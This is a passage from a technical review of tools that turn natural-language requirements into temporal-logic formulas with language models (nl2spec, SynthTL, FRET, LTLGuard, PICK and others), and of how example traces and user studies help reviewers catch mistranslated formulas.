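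An experiment by Cosler and colleagues suggests that this happens in practice. They took 11 sentences that Codex had translated correctly and Bloom, an open-source model, had not. When they gave Bloom the phrase translations from Codex, it got four of the 11 right. The other seven stayed wrong, even though the phrase translations came from runs in which Codex had produced a correct formula.

A list of phrases can also hide a misreading of an operator. The nl2spec paper's opening example requires that, "globally", two grants never coincide "until it is allowed". The tool translates this as G(¬(g0 ∧ g1) U a), which Cosler and colleagues call correct. But U holds only if permission eventually comes, and G requires this from every state, so permission must be given infinitely often. A reader who takes U to mean weak until would not notice this from a row that pairs "until" with U.

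Missing sub-formulas are even harder to find. Suppose a model translates "The red light is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first" as F(r ∧ X G ¬r). It could explain r ∧ X G ¬r as "on in exactly one state" and F as "not necessarily the first", and both rows would look plausible. But the formula doesn't require red to be off in the earlier states, and the list has no row for this missing requirement because it covers only what the formula contains. The user could add a row, but would first have to notice that the requirement is missing, and no phrase in the sentence corresponds to it.

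### SynthTL: a program puts the parts together

Mendoza, Hahn and Trippel (2024), who had earlier worked on nl2spec, present a tool called SynthTL in *Translating Natural Language to Temporal Logics with Large Language Models*. A language model splits the instruction into phrases and replaces each with a placeholder, then splits those phrases again, which produces a tree. At each level, the model writes a small formula over the placeholders. A program, rather than the model, substitutes the lower formulas into the higher ones.

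One of the paper's examples comes from the specification of a data bus, the set of connections that carries data between parts of a chip. The formula for "read transaction is in progress and HREADY is high" is C ∧ D, where C stands for the signal HREADY and D for a read transaction, which has its own formula, ¬HWRITE ∧ (HTRANS_SEQ ∨ HTRANS_NONSEQ). The program substitutes both into C ∧ D, with their brackets, and inserts the result into the full requirement.

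This lets a reviewer check the nesting. For the sentence about requests and grants, the top level would read "Every A is eventually followed by B", and the reviewer would choose between G(A → F B) and (G A) → F B. The choice still requires understanding temporal logic, and a reviewer can get it wrong. But if every level is right, so is the whole formula, because the program can't rearrange anything.

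Mendoza and colleagues tested SynthTL on three parts of the bus specification, each between 268 and 643 words long, whereas the sentences in the nl2spec experiment averaged ten words. They ran each part with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and SynthTL arrived at a correct formula in all six runs after human corrections. In the GPT-4 run on the bus controller, for example, the reviewer inspected 92 items and corrected 17 formulas and 12 ways of splitting a phrase, in a tree of 58 nodes. The formulas that the reviewer had to inspect were on average 2.43% as long as the complete formula.

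nl2spec failed in all six runs, although the researchers gave it only correct parts. They started with the smallest parts and supplied larger ones whenever the model assembled them wrongly. Both models are old now, and a current one might do better at combining dozens of parts. But substitution is a mechanical job that a program does without error, so there is little reason to give it to a model.

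The six runs don't show how well ordinary reviewers would do. The paper calls its reviewer an "oracle" and evaluates the results against formulas that other researchers had already written by hand for the same bus. It reports no test with users who had to decide for themselves whether each part was right.

Placeholders also have to stand for a continuous piece of the sentence. In the running example, the meaning of "exactly one" is spread over the whole formula (¬r) U (r ∧ X G ¬r), in which r appears three times. SynthTL could turn "the red light is on" into a placeholder, but the rest would remain a single node containing all the difficulty. In a similar method by Ma and colleagues, a model first breaks a requirement into a hierarchy of clauses, and rules then produce the LTL.

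If an implementation of the hardware design exists, SynthTL can use it to choose between several acceptable readings of an ambiguous phrase. A model checker, a program that tests whether every behaviour of a design satisfies a formula, searches for a combination of readings that the design satisfies. If there is none, the tool marks the parts of the tree that could be responsible. In tests with one deliberately corrupted part, the marked parts always included the corrupted one but covered 57% of the tree on average. A stricter filter reduced this to 38.5%, and the marked parts still included the corrupted one 97.1% of the time.

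The search can hide design faults during validation. If a phrase has two plausible readings and a faulty design satisfies only the unintended one, the tool will select that reading, and the faulty design will satisfy the specification.

### Explanations and timelines for non-experts

In Newcomb and Ochoa's August 2026 study, each formula has a one- or two-paragraph explanation that also links phrases to operators, but is written for people who don't know LTL. The researchers found the explanations particularly helpful for difficult formulas and concluded that they made the formulas easier to understand, but this is their own impression, since no non-expert took part. Unlike the lists in nl2spec, the explanations had no editing function, so a developer who spots an error would have to change the formula or ask for a new one.

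Because explanations may not be enough, Newcomb and Ochoa recommend adding drawings from a tool called ltl2timeline. Li, Gurushankar and colleagues, in *What’s in a Name?*, presented it in 2023. The tool converts a formula into an automaton, turns that into a regular expression (a compact description of permitted sequences) and draws the result from left to right:

- Each node is one state and contains the condition that must hold there. The number 1 means that anything is allowed.
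- An egg-shaped node may repeat any finite number of times, including zero.
- A grey box repeats forever.
- Parallel lines are alternatives.

A drawing therefore covers every trace that the formula allows, which makes it more complete than a set of examples. Applied by hand to the three formulas for "exactly one state", the rules give:

| Formula | Timeline |
|---|---|
| (¬r) U (r ∧ X G ¬r) (correct) | red off any number of times, red on, then red off forever |
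| F(r ∧ X G ¬r) | **anything** any number of times, red on, then red off forever |
| G(r → X G ¬r) | the same line as the correct formula, or **red off forever** |

The drawings show the faults that the fluent English hid. In the drawing of the first wrong formula, the opening node contains a 1 instead of ¬r, and the drawing of the other has a second line on which red never comes on. Each drawing has to account for every state, so it shows what the formula leaves open.

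Newcomb and Ochoa's illustration may contain an error of this kind. It is a timeline of (f ∨ ¬a) → X e, which GPT 5.2 wrote for the first of their 15 requirements. As printed, the formula has no G, so it constrains only the first two states, and any timeline of it must end in a box that allows everything. Yet the researchers marked all 30 formulas for that requirement as correct. The requirement may concern only the start, or they may have overlooked the missing G.

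Li and colleagues prove that their drawings represent exactly the traces that satisfy the formula. They list the tool, this proof and a set of worked examples as their contributions, but no test with readers. Newcomb and Ochoa discuss the drawings but don't test them either, so it is still an assumption that people will read them correctly. A reader has to learn what the boxes and shapes mean, and the drawings grow quickly when a formula has many propositions or several interlocking conditions. The tool uses a few rules to simplify them, but doesn't try to find the simplest possible drawing because that would take too much computation.

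### Correcting structured English instead of the formula

Another solution is to let people edit sentences that have only one possible meaning. FRET, a requirements tool from NASA, uses a structured English called FRETish. *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) describes FRETish's fields using a real requirement for an autopilot that must pull the aircraft up when a sensor exceeds its limits. One plausible version of the requirement is "while !standby & support & !fail, upon limit, at next point pullup".

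| Field | In the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | while !standby & support & !fail | The periods when the requirement applies |
| Condition | upon limit | What triggers the response |
| Timing | at next point | When the response must come |
| Response | pullup | What must then be true |

A full sentence also names the component and contains the word "shall", neither of which affects the formula. A fixed algorithm translates each sentence into exactly one formula. If the pull-up should come at once, the user replaces "at next point" with "immediately", and the algorithm updates the formula. In nl2spec, the same correction would go through the language model, which could also alter something else.

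The fields can also make errors easier to see. In this structured English, the faulty parking lot rule would require the robot to "immediately" satisfy ¬parking_lot_2, meaning in the first state. A reviewer who compares this with "never enter parking lot 2" has a fair chance of noticing the mismatch, because a wrong word is easier to spot than a missing G.

But words with an exact definition can still mislead people who don't know it. In ordinary English, "upon" and "whenever" mean nearly the same thing. In FRETish, "upon limit" triggers a response when the limit is first exceeded, while "whenever limit" triggers one at every step where it is exceeded. If the sensor reading stays above its limit for ten steps, "upon" requires one pull-up command and "whenever" requires ten. The choice matters because the original requirement's wording, "latching" a pull-up, doesn't settle how long the command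 should last.

FRET explains a requirement sentence in plain English and with a diagram of the period in which the requirement applies, and its simulator shows traces for the formula. The simulator handles one formula at a time, so it can show how "upon" behaves but doesn't look for a trace on which "upon" and "whenever" differ. To see the difference, the user has to think of trying a reading that stays high for several steps.

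Newcomb and Ochoa object that engineers who use structured English have to learn the templates, the assumptions behind them and the cases in which they don't apply. Language models can write the structured English instead, as they do in ARTEMIS, the tool that Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues built on FRETish. The reviewer's task then resembles checking a back-translation, except that the English is guaranteed to match the formula. It is still unknown whether people judge FRETish more accurately than LTL. Siu and colleagues found no benefit from indented English in their experiment, but that English had no fields for scope or timing.

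Li and colleagues mention two other tools that apply the same idea. Several automotive and railway projects have used Hanfor to express requirements in fixed sentence patterns, and AutoTap lets people write rules for smart devices in structured English.

Editors that spare the user from writing formulas are older than language models. PROPEL, from the early 2000s, started from common requirement patterns and required the user to settle details that English often leaves out, such as whether the triggering event may happen again before the response. A later version did this through a series of questions. ViSpec, from 2015, let users build timed requirements for real-valued signals graphically. Its developers tried it with experts and non-experts, but the participants used it to create requirements, not to review formulas a machine had written.

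### What a tool can check after each edit

Whichever form the user edits, software can test the resulting formula within certain limits. Three checks need only the formulas themselves:

| Check | Question | Example of a fault it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Is this a well-formed formula? | G(a → ) |
| Contradiction | Does any trace satisfy all the formulas together? | G ¬request alongside F request |
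| Trivial truth | Does any trace violate the formula? | F(r → X r) |

The last example could result from an editing mistake. G(r → X r) means that once red is on, it stays on. If the user changes G to F, the formula becomes true of every trace. Either red is off in some state, which makes the implication true there, or red is always on, so it is also on in the next state. SynthTL discards trivially true or false sub-formulas before a reviewer sees them.

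LTLGuard, which Andresel and colleagues presented in March 2026, runs the first two checks. A parser reads each formula and returns any error message to the language model, which tries again. If the formulas contradict one another, the tool reports a smaller group of them that conflict, so the engineer knows where to look.

A formula with correct syntax can still have the wrong meaning. On 70 test sentences, the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 without help produced valid formulas 95.7% of the time and correct ones 68.5%. When the researchers put the grammar in the prompt, blocked invalid symbols and returned the parser's messages, validity rose to 98.5% but accuracy fell to 52.8%. Accuracy rose to 74.2% only when the tool also supplied translations of similar sentences.

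LTLGuard also sends contradictions back to the model so that it can try to resolve them. This helps if a mistranslation caused the contradiction. But if the requirements themselves conflict, as in the paper's example of requests that must be granted but never will be, the model can remove the contradiction only by mistranslating at least one requirement. An engineer should therefore see the conflict before the model tries to resolve it.

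The contradiction check also depends on the formulas using propositions consistently. In one test, LTLGuard used the proposition "grant" for two versions of a requirement and "granted" for the third. Andresel and colleagues reasonably counted all three as correct, because they judged each formula separately. But in a joint specification, the solver would treat "grant" and "granted" as unrelated and find no conflict between F grant and G ¬granted. Newcomb and Ochoa found separate propositions for successful and unsuccessful connections, which would cause the same problem.

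A stronger check tests whether a specification is realisable, meaning that some system could satisfy it whatever its surroundings do. FRET passes requirements to other programs for this analysis. The check could expose the mistranslation of "no request shall be granted" as G ¬request, even if no other formula contradicts it. A system can't stop people from making requests, so no system could guarantee that formula. The user would have to tell the tool which propositions the system controls.

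Software can also compare the formula before and after an edit. Such a comparison would have shown Cosler and colleagues that adding brackets around a U b did not change the formula's meaning. When an edit does change the meaning, the tool could show a trace that only one version allows. In a related approach, users revise the instruction itself while the tool keeps the traces they have already judged.

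Rewording an instruction needs a safeguard like this because it can introduce new errors. The best version of LTLGuard correctly translated "Every message is eventually delivered" as G(message → F delivered), but it translated "No message is left undelivered" as G delivered, which requires a delivery in every state. The second formula still passes all three basic checks, because it parses, some traces satisfy it, and others violate it.

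The same is true of a deadline of 120 seconds instead of 60, of the override rule that omits its prohibition, and of F safe where the writer meant G F safe. The parking lot formula passes both before and after someone adds the missing G, so the user can't tell from a clean result on these checks whether an edit has repaired the formula.

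## How do example traces reveal a wrong formula?

The faulty parking lot formula, F street_5 ∧ ¬parking_lot_2, passes the basic automatic checks, but a single trace can expose the error. In this trace, the robot starts on the road, drives through parking lot 2 and arrives at street 5. The formula allows this, but anyone who wanted the robot to stay out of the lot will reject the trace, even if they can't read the formula. It is hard to find such a trace among the infinitely many that don't reveal the error.

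### From a formula to a trace

Software usually finds traces with an automaton, a diagram of nodes and arrows that reads a trace one state at a time. The automaton can follow an arrow only if the current state meets that arrow's condition, such as "red is off". The simplest common kind for infinite traces is the Büchi automaton, in which some nodes are marked as accepting. According to the documentation of Spot, a free library for LTL and automata, a Büchi automaton accepts a trace if it passes through an accepting node infinitely often.

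The automaton for G(r → X G ¬r), a formula that allows at most one red state, needs only two nodes, both accepting. It stays in the first node while red is off, moves to the second when red comes on, and then stays there as long as red is off. The second node has no arrow for "red is on", so the automaton rejects any trace with another red state.

To find a satisfying trace, a program looks for a path from the starting node to a loop that contains an accepting node. The conditions along the path and around the loop determine the trace, which is why tools show traces as a finite part followed by a loop. EPITA's *Using Spot for teaching LTL and ω-automata* (2026) shows how to do this. In the two-node example, the program could loop in the first node and return "off forever", or move to the second node after one step and return "off, on, then off forever".

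To find a violating trace, the program negates the formula and searches again. The negation of G(r → X G ¬r) requires at least two red states, so the search might return "on, on, then off forever". If the search finds no suitable loop, no trace violates the formula, so the formula is trivially true.

### Why most traces reveal nothing

A trace that every plausible formula allows, such as "off, on, then off forever" in the running example, doesn't help a reviewer choose between them. A program that looks for the simplest satisfying trace is more likely to return an unhelpful one. For G(request → F grant), it may well return a trace in which no request ever arrives, which doesn't show when the formula requires a grant.

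Violating traces can be just as uninformative, and for some faults they always are. The two wrong formulas in the running example are too permissive but never too strict, so the correct formula also forbids every trace they forbid, and the reviewer will agree that each one should be forbidden. The same is true of the parking lot formula. To notice the error, the reviewer has to see a trace that the formula allows if it is only too permissive, or one that it forbids if it is only too strict.

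*NeuroSTAR* (2026) uses example traces to evaluate LTLf translations of sections of a driving code, for which the researchers had no correct formulas. For each generated formula, they computed a shortest violating trace and asked three raters whether the trace also broke the rule in the driving code. The formula passed if a majority said it did.

This test can catch a formula that forbids legal driving if the chosen trace shows legal driving. It cannot catch a missing G like the one in the parking lot rule. *NeuroSTAR* acknowledges that one violating trace does not show whether the full sets of accepted and rejected traces match the rule, and suggests adding more traces of both kinds.

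### Traces that separate two formulas

A more useful trace is one on which two candidate formulas, A and B, disagree. Such a distinguishing trace satisfies

(A ∧ ¬B) ∨ (¬A ∧ B).

The left-hand part describes traces that A allows and B forbids, and the right-hand part describes the reverse. A program can search for a trace that satisfies this formula as it would for any other formula. Whether the reviewer accepts or rejects the trace, the answer counts against one of the two candidates.

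If no trace distinguishes A from B, the formulas are equivalent and the reviewer doesn't need to choose between them. Spot's *Testing the equivalence of two formulas* describes how the library checks for equivalence. The library translates both formulas and their negations into four automata, then combines the automata for A and ¬B, and those for B and ¬A. Each combination accepts only the traces that both of its parts accept. If neither combination accepts any trace, the formulas are equivalent. For example, (a U b) U a is equivalent to b U a. Spot also has a web page where users can compare two formulas. According to *Teaching LTL and ω-Automata with Spot*, the page returns distinguishing traces when they exist. With FRET's simulator, users have to search for these traces themselves.

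For the running example, three traces are enough to show how the candidates differ:

| Trace | (¬r) U (r ∧ X G ¬r) (correct) | F(r ∧ X G ¬r) | G(r → X G ¬r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| off, on, then off forever | allows | allows | allows |
| on, on, then off forever | forbids | allows | forbids |
| off forever | forbids | forbids | allows |

Someone who wants red to be on in exactly one state will reject the second and third traces. Rejecting "on, on, then off forever" rules out F(r ∧ X G ¬r), and rejecting "off forever" rules out G(r → X G ¬r), which leaves the correct formula.

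A person who reviews only G(r → X G ¬r) has to think of the trace in which red never comes on. Here the software finds that trace without any information about what the user wants, because the trace satisfies some candidate formulas and violates others.

Distinguishing traces can also resolve an ambiguity that a back-translation would repeat. For "every request is followed by a grant", a tool could show a trace in which the grant comes two states after the request. Only the loosest reading of the sentence allows this trace, so the user shows whether such a delay is acceptable by accepting or rejecting it.

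### LTLTalk: one demonstration and a few questions

*Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language* (Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar, 2020) presents LTLTalk, an early system built on this idea and designed for people who want to instruct a robot without learning LTL. LTLTalk predates the use of large language models for translation. The robot moves around a grid of wet and dry tiles and picks up coloured objects. When LTLTalk can't interpret an instruction, the user demonstrates the task once by steering the robot.

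One demonstration fits a huge number of formulas, so LTLTalk assumes that the user stopped as soon as the task was complete and picked up nothing unnecessary. It then treats every shortened version of the demonstration, and every version in which the robot picks up less, as an example of failure. The user never has to show how not to do the task, which Gavran and colleagues say people find confusing.

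A constraint solver then looks for formulas that fit these examples. It prefers short formulas and those whose operators and propositions resemble words in the instruction. For "take one red item from (7,4)", the paper gives four candidates:

- pick up one red item there
- pick up one item of any colour there
- pick up every red item there
- cross a wet tile before picking up every red item there

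LTLTalk first shows a grid with a single green triangle at (7,4), which the robot picks up. The user rejects this, which rules out the candidate that accepts any colour. Next, the robot reaches (7,4) without touching water and picks up one of two red items. The user accepts this, which rules out the last two wrong candidates and leaves the correct one.

To keep these examples easy to judge, the solver looks for the shortest trace and the emptiest starting grid it can find. It also includes the rules of the robot's world, so the robot can't walk through a wall or do two things at once. A search that used only the two formulas could return a trace in which the robot is in two places at the same time.

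Gavran and colleagues tested LTLTalk on ten tasks, with five runs each. Before any questions, the intended formula was the top candidate in 15 of the 50 runs and among the top five in 38. After an average of 2.4 questions, LTLTalk had found the intended formula in 38 runs. The questions seem to have identified the intended formula whenever it was among the top five. The researchers knew the intended formulas in advance and describe no test participants, so these results don't show how reliably people would answer.

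LTLTalk also handles only tasks that the robot can finish. Its formulas can require the robot to stay dry until it reaches a tile, but not to stay out of a parking lot forever. They also cannot express "exactly one red state", because no finite part of a trace can prove that red will stay off. *Interactive Learning from Natural Language* (2022) describes a similar approach for STL, which infers a formula from a description, a few demonstrations and questions to the user.

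### PICK: candidates from a language model

A language model can supply the candidates, so the user no longer has to demonstrate anything. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) presents PICK, a tool that works this way. It supports LTL, access-control policies and regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. So far only the version for regular expressions is available as a finished product, while the LTL version was used in a user study.

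PICK can use candidate formulas from any source, such as several language models or repeated requests to one. Software can also generate candidates by altering a formula at random or, as the LTL Tutor does, to match a known misconception. Prasad and colleagues recommend about four candidates. PICK treats equivalent formulas as one candidate but keeps every version so that the user can choose the most readable one at the end.

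PICK shows the user two traces at a time, and the user accepts or rejects each or answers "unsure". Research on learning suggests that people notice a feature more easily when they see contrasting examples side by side. If two candidate formulas remain and one allows every trace that the other does and more, PICK can show one trace that both allow and one that only the more permissive formula allows. If each allows traces that the other forbids, PICK can show one trace that only the first allows and one that only the second allows. With more candidates, it looks for traces that split them into groups.

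PICK stops searching after about a second, even if it hasn't found the best possible pair, because a long wait would interrupt the user. Prasad and colleagues also point out that people misjudge some traces, so a mathematically optimal pair might not help much in practice.

### How the votes count

Every answer counts for or against all the candidates:

- If the user accepts a trace, each candidate that allows it gets an upvote and each candidate that forbids it gets a downvote.
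- If the user rejects a trace, each candidate that allows it gets a downvote. The others get nothing.
- "Unsure" has no effect.

By default, two downvotes eliminate a candidate, and a candidate needs at least one upvote to win. Users can change both numbers. Rejecting a trace adds no upvotes. Otherwise, a formula could win because the user had rejected everything else, even if they had not accepted any behaviour it allows.

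The designers first tried eliminating a candidate after a single downvote, which meant that one careless answer could eliminate the correct formula. In pilot tests with regular expressions, many participants ended up with no candidates at all. Raising the threshold to two downvotes made this less common, by 27% on average across the problems.

This table shows how a session with the three formulas for "exactly one red state" might go. Each cell shows the upvotes and downvotes so far.

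| Round | Trace | Answer | Correct formula | F(r ∧ X G ¬r) | G(r → X G ¬r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on, on, then off forever | reject | 0 up, 0 down | 0 up, 1 down | 0 up, 0 down |
| 1 | off forever | reject | 0 up, 0 down | 0 up, 1 down | 0 up, 1 down |
| 2 | on, off, on, then off forever | reject | 0 up, 0 down | 0 up, 2 down | 0 up, 1 down |
| 2 | off, on, on, then off forever | reject | 0 up, 0 down | 0 up, 3 down | 0 up, 1 down |
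| 3 | off, on, then off forever | accept | 1 up, 0 down | 1 up, 3 down | 1 up, 1 down |
| 3 | on forever | reject | 1 up, 0 down | 1 up, 3 down | 1 up, 1 down |

F(r ∧ X G ¬r) is eliminated after the third answer. G(r → X G ¬r) is harder to eliminate because it differs from the correct formula on only one trace, "off forever", so no second trace could add the missing downvote. When fewer distinguishing traces exist than the threshold requires, PICK lowers the threshold to the number available. One downvote is then enough to eliminate G(r → X G ¬r), and the correct formula wins with its single upvote.

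The lower threshold removes the protection against careless answers. If the user accepted "off forever" by mistake, the resulting downvote would eliminate the correct formula, and G(r → X G ¬r) would win. The user can still fix this, since PICK lists all earlier answers and lets the user change them. It also keeps counting votes for eliminated candidates, so a corrected answer can restore one.

### What an empty result means

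Sometimes the user's answers eliminate every candidate. Prasad and colleagues give three possible reasons:

- The user misjudged a trace.
- The model produced no correct formula, either through its own error or because the instruction was poorly worded.
- The user hadn't decided what they wanted and gave inconsistent answers.

They argue that accepting the model's output without checking would have been dangerous in any of these cases. That is too strong for the first, where the model may have been right and the user wrong. PICK can't identify which of the three reasons applies, but an empty result at least makes the user look again, and the list of earlier answers is a good place to start.

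If the instruction was the problem, the user can reword it and keep their earlier answers. PICK gets new candidates from the model and immediately applies those answers to them. Suppose the user first wrote "the red light comes on once" and rejected the traces "off forever" and "on, on, then off forever". After they change the wording to "the red light is on in exactly one state", any new candidate that allows one of those traces starts with a downvote.

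PICK also sends the judged traces to the model with the new wording. The model may still produce a formula that contradicts them, but PICK checks the new formulas against the same traces, so the mistake will show up in the votes. Keeping the old answers suits a user who has changed only the wording. If they have also changed their mind about what the light should do, they have to correct those answers too.

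### When every candidate has the same fault

Distinguishing traces show where the candidates differ, so they can miss a fault that all the candidates share. Suppose a model produces two formulas for the parking lot instruction. One is the faulty F street_5 ∧ ¬parking_lot_2, and the other is F street_5, which omits the ban altogether. They differ only on traces in which the robot starts in the lot and later reaches street 5. The user rejects those traces, which eliminates F street_5. If the user then accepts a trace in which the robot drives straight to street 5, the faulty formula is selected.

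This process need not include a trace in which the robot enters the lot later. PICK may show one by chance, since it also takes traces from the last remaining candidate, and a user who wants more certainty can ask for more traces after a winner emerges. But the formula allows so many harmless trips that a few random traces could easily all avoid the lot.

One of LTLTalk's tasks was to "get one item from (1, 2) and one from (3, 1)", in either order. With its original size limit, LTLTalk couldn't construct the intended formula. After the researchers raised the limit, it still returned a formula that required the robot to visit (1, 2) first, which was shorter than the intended one and fitted the single demonstration. A trace with the visits in the opposite order would have exposed the error, but evidently none of the questions included one. When the researchers supplied a second demonstration,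 LTLTalk found the right formula.

Shared faults are a realistic risk, since most of the models that Newcomb and Ochoa tested got the override requirement wrong every time. If one of those models supplied all the candidates, the best outcome would be an empty result, which the user would reach only after seeing traces that count against every candidate.

Adding deliberately altered formulas to the list of candidates is a partial solution. If software adds a G in front of ¬parking_lot_2, the new candidate differs from the faulty one on exactly the traces in which the robot starts outside the lot, enters it later and reaches street 5. The user will now see such a trace, and the list includes the correct formula. *STLInspector*, an entry in the SLEBoK catalogue, describes a tool from 2017 that uses the same principle for STL. The tool alters a candidate formula to imitate typical mistakes and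 shows test signals to the engineer, who decides whether each one meets the written requirement. This method can find only mistakes that the tool's designers thought of, but the surveys of LTL misconceptions provide a good starting list.

### Why traces can't prove that a formula is right

There is also a limit that better candidates can't remove. Suppose a user wants F p, meaning that p is true at some point, with no deadline. Compare it with the formula "p within N steps":

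p ∨ X p ∨ X X p ∨ … ∨ Xᴺ p

For any particular N, a trace in which p first becomes true after N + 1 steps separates F p from the formula with an N-step deadline, because the trace satisfies F p and violates the other formula. But no finite set of judged traces separates F p from *every* formula with a deadline.

Suppose a user has judged any finite set of traces correctly according to F p. In the rejected traces, p is never true, so "p within N steps" also forbids them for any N. In each accepted trace, p first becomes true after some number of steps. If N is the largest of these numbers, "p within N steps" allows every accepted trace, so it agrees with all of the user's answers but still differs from F p.

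A user who has approved delays of 3, 10 and 50 steps has not shown that they would accept a delay of 51. PICK can still choose between F p and a formula with a 60-step deadline when both are on the list, because a finite number of traces can always separate a finite number of candidates. But the winner is only the best formula on the list, and infinitely many other formulas also fit the user's answers.

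ten Cate, Fisman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples*, examined how far this problem extends. They asked which sets of operators are simple enough that a finite number of judged traces can identify any formula built from them, assuming that the alternatives use the same operators. For finite traces, they give a complete answer. Only six combinations and their subsets work, and all six are very limited. None includes U, and none includes both "and" and "or". Even a language with only F and "and" fails.

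Infinite traces help a little. Two are enough to identify F(p ∧ q) among the formulas over p and q that use only F, "and", "or" and the constants true and false. The user accepts a trace in which p and q are true together once, and rejects one in which they are true at alternating steps forever. But no finite set of ordinary infinite traces identifies F(p ∧ q ∧ F(r ∧ F(p ∧ q))) among formulas that use only F and "and".

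ten Cate and colleagues then tried more powerful examples. The first kind, called a transfinite trace, continues after an infinite stretch has ended. If p is false throughout the infinite stretch and true immediately after it, the trace satisfies F p but violates "p within N steps" for every N. No robot will ever produce such a trace, and it would be odd to ask a user about one.

A schematic example is more practical. It is a pattern that stands for many finite traces at once, such as "p is false any number of times, then true". Every trace that fits this pattern satisfies F p, but for any deadline N, p becomes true too late in some of them. A user who accepts the whole pattern therefore rules out every deadline at once. Such patterns resemble the timelines that Li and colleagues draw, in which a node may repeat any number of times.

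A finite set of schematic examples is enough for any formula built from "and", "or", the constants true and false, and a version of F that ignores the present state. This is an improvement, but the result applies to finite traces, and the language has no G, U or negation, so it can't express the parking lot rule. The known upper limit on the size of the example sets also grows extremely fast with the length of the formula. A pattern is also harder to judge than a trace because the user must decide whether *every* trace that fits it is acceptable, which is part of the problem that concrete traces were supposed to avoid.

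A weaker but more attainable goal is to guide a particular program to the right formula. Ten Cate and colleagues show that, for any LTL formula on finite traces, suitable examples can lead a program that tries formulas in a fixed order to the intended one, and that further correct examples won't change its answer. LTLTalk's preference for short formulas works similarly. After a few traces with long delays, F p is much shorter than any formula with a deadline that still fits the traces. The preference therefore helps a user who wants F p but hinders one who wants a deadline of 200 steps.

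### Traces that are hard to judge

The method also depends on the user judging each trace correctly. Prasad and colleagues used LTL problems about a panel with three lights. They report that traces of two or three states can distinguish even large formulas, though they don't claim that this is always true. An access request has the same few parts however long the policy is, but an LTL trace has no such limit on its length.

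Traces are also harder to read when they have more propositions. A trace with three states and three lights contains nine values, whereas one with three states and twenty propositions contains sixty. Most of the sixty may have nothing to do with the difference between the candidates, but the user doesn't know which. PICK can highlight the differences between the two examples in a pair, which should help most when they are nearly identical. A tool could also hide propositions that don't affect the outcome, though the user might need some of them to picture the situation.

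Some distinguishing traces can be short even when the delay they describe is long. Take the rover that has to leave the blast zone within 60 seconds, and a faulty formula that gives it 120. With the propositions deadline_60 and deadline_120, three states are enough:

1. The rover places the explosive.
2. The 60-second deadline passes with the rover still in the blast zone.
3. The rover leaves before 120 seconds are up.

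If the trace had one state per second instead, the user would have to read through more than 60 of them.

The shortest trace isn't always the clearest. Prasad and colleagues give an example from regular expressions, where the date 10-10-2012 might separate two candidates without showing whether the day or the month comes first. A language model might suggest 22-04-2012, which shows that the day comes first. PICK therefore adds examples from the model to the ones it computes, and lets users edit the examples.

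Experience with databases suggests that this problem is serious. In the APEL system, people judge the results of candidate database queries, much as they judge traces in PICK. According to Prasad and colleagues, participants had trouble with results that required a lot of calculation, even though APEL's developers used fairly small databases. Users could have similar trouble with a trace if they have to count steps or track several overlapping requests.

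### Borderline trajectories in STL

An STL formula can also be wrong by a small amount, for example if it sets a distance of 100 metres where the user wanted 120. The borderline trajectories that Hurley and colleagues suggested showing to reviewers might reveal such an error.

To find them, software would calculate robustness, the margin by which a trajectory satisfies the formula. It combines the margins of the formula's parts:

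- G takes the smallest margin in its time interval, because the condition has to hold throughout.
- F takes the largest, because one good moment is enough.
- "And" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger.

A trajectory's robustness is positive if it satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. The software could search for trajectories that the robot can follow and whose robustness is positive but as small as possible.

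Suppose a rover must stay more than 100 metres from an explosive charge for a whole minute, but the formula is F[0,60](d > 100) instead of G[0,60](d > 100). A borderline trajectory might briefly take the rover to 101 metres, then straight back to the charge. This trajectory satisfies the formula with robustness 1, and a reviewer would probably see at once that something is wrong.

But the fault can also appear in trajectories that aren't borderline. If the rover drove out to 300 metres and then returned to the charge within the minute, robustness would be 200 even though the result would be just as dangerous. Low robustness is therefore a better guide to wrong thresholds than to wrong operators. Looking for low robustness can also miss trajectories in which the rover barely meets the deadline. If the rover is at 99 metres after 59 seconds and reaches 150 metres at the last moment, robustness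 is 50, although the rover had less than a second to spare. To find such cases, the software would need to measure the margin in time as well as in distance.

Distinguishing traces can reveal some of the same borderline cases more directly. If the candidates are G[0,60](d > 100) and G[0,60](d > 120), any trajectory that separates them must stay beyond 100 metres but come within 120 at some point, so the user judges a distance between the two thresholds. STLInspector's approach would produce such examples if its altered formulas included a changed threshold, but it chooses signals to expose particular mistakes rather than to find the smallest margin. Hurley and colleagues neither built nor tested a tool for their proposal, and it is unclear whether anyone has since.

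## Do reviewers make fewer mistakes when they judge traces?

A distinguishing trace exposes a wrong formula only if the reviewer judges it correctly. Prasad and colleagues tested how well people do this in three user studies of PICK, their tool that turns such judgements into votes on candidates. One study used LTL, and the other two used regular expressions and access-control policies. The participants came from Prolific, where people take part in online studies for pay.

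### Fifty novices and three LTL problems

For the LTL study, the researchers recruited 50 people who had programming experience and said they were familiar with Boolean logic. Participants didn't need to know LTL. After a tutorial that introduced a panel with three lights, they practiced on three or four traces with feedback. They then worked on three problems. In each, they read an English sentence and, without seeing any formulas, accepted or rejected traces until PICK had one candidate left or none.

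The candidates were formulas that people trained in LTL had written for the same sentences in a 2022 survey by Greenman and colleagues and in its 2024 successor. The wrong candidates were therefore real human mistakes. The surveys also recorded how often trained people wrote a correct formula, which gave the researchers a point of comparison.

The novices using PICK reached the correct formula in 84 of 150 cases (56.0%). The trained participants wrote a correct formula in 104 of 240 cases (43.3%) in the 2022 survey and 59 of 134 (44.0%) in the 2024 survey.

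These totals hide large differences between the problems. The odds ratios below come from the data Prasad and colleagues published with their paper. A ratio above 1 means the novices did better than the trained group.

| Sentence | Candidates | Median judgements (everyone) | Median judgements (correct outcomes) | Odds ratio, 2022 survey | Odds ratio, 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red is on in exactly one state | 9 | 13 | 14 | 6.27 | 6.38 |
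| Red is on for zero or more states, then off for good | 7 | 10 | 16 | 1.64 | 1.18 |
| Whenever red is on, blue is on then or later | 3 | 8 | 8 | 0.47 | 0.64 |

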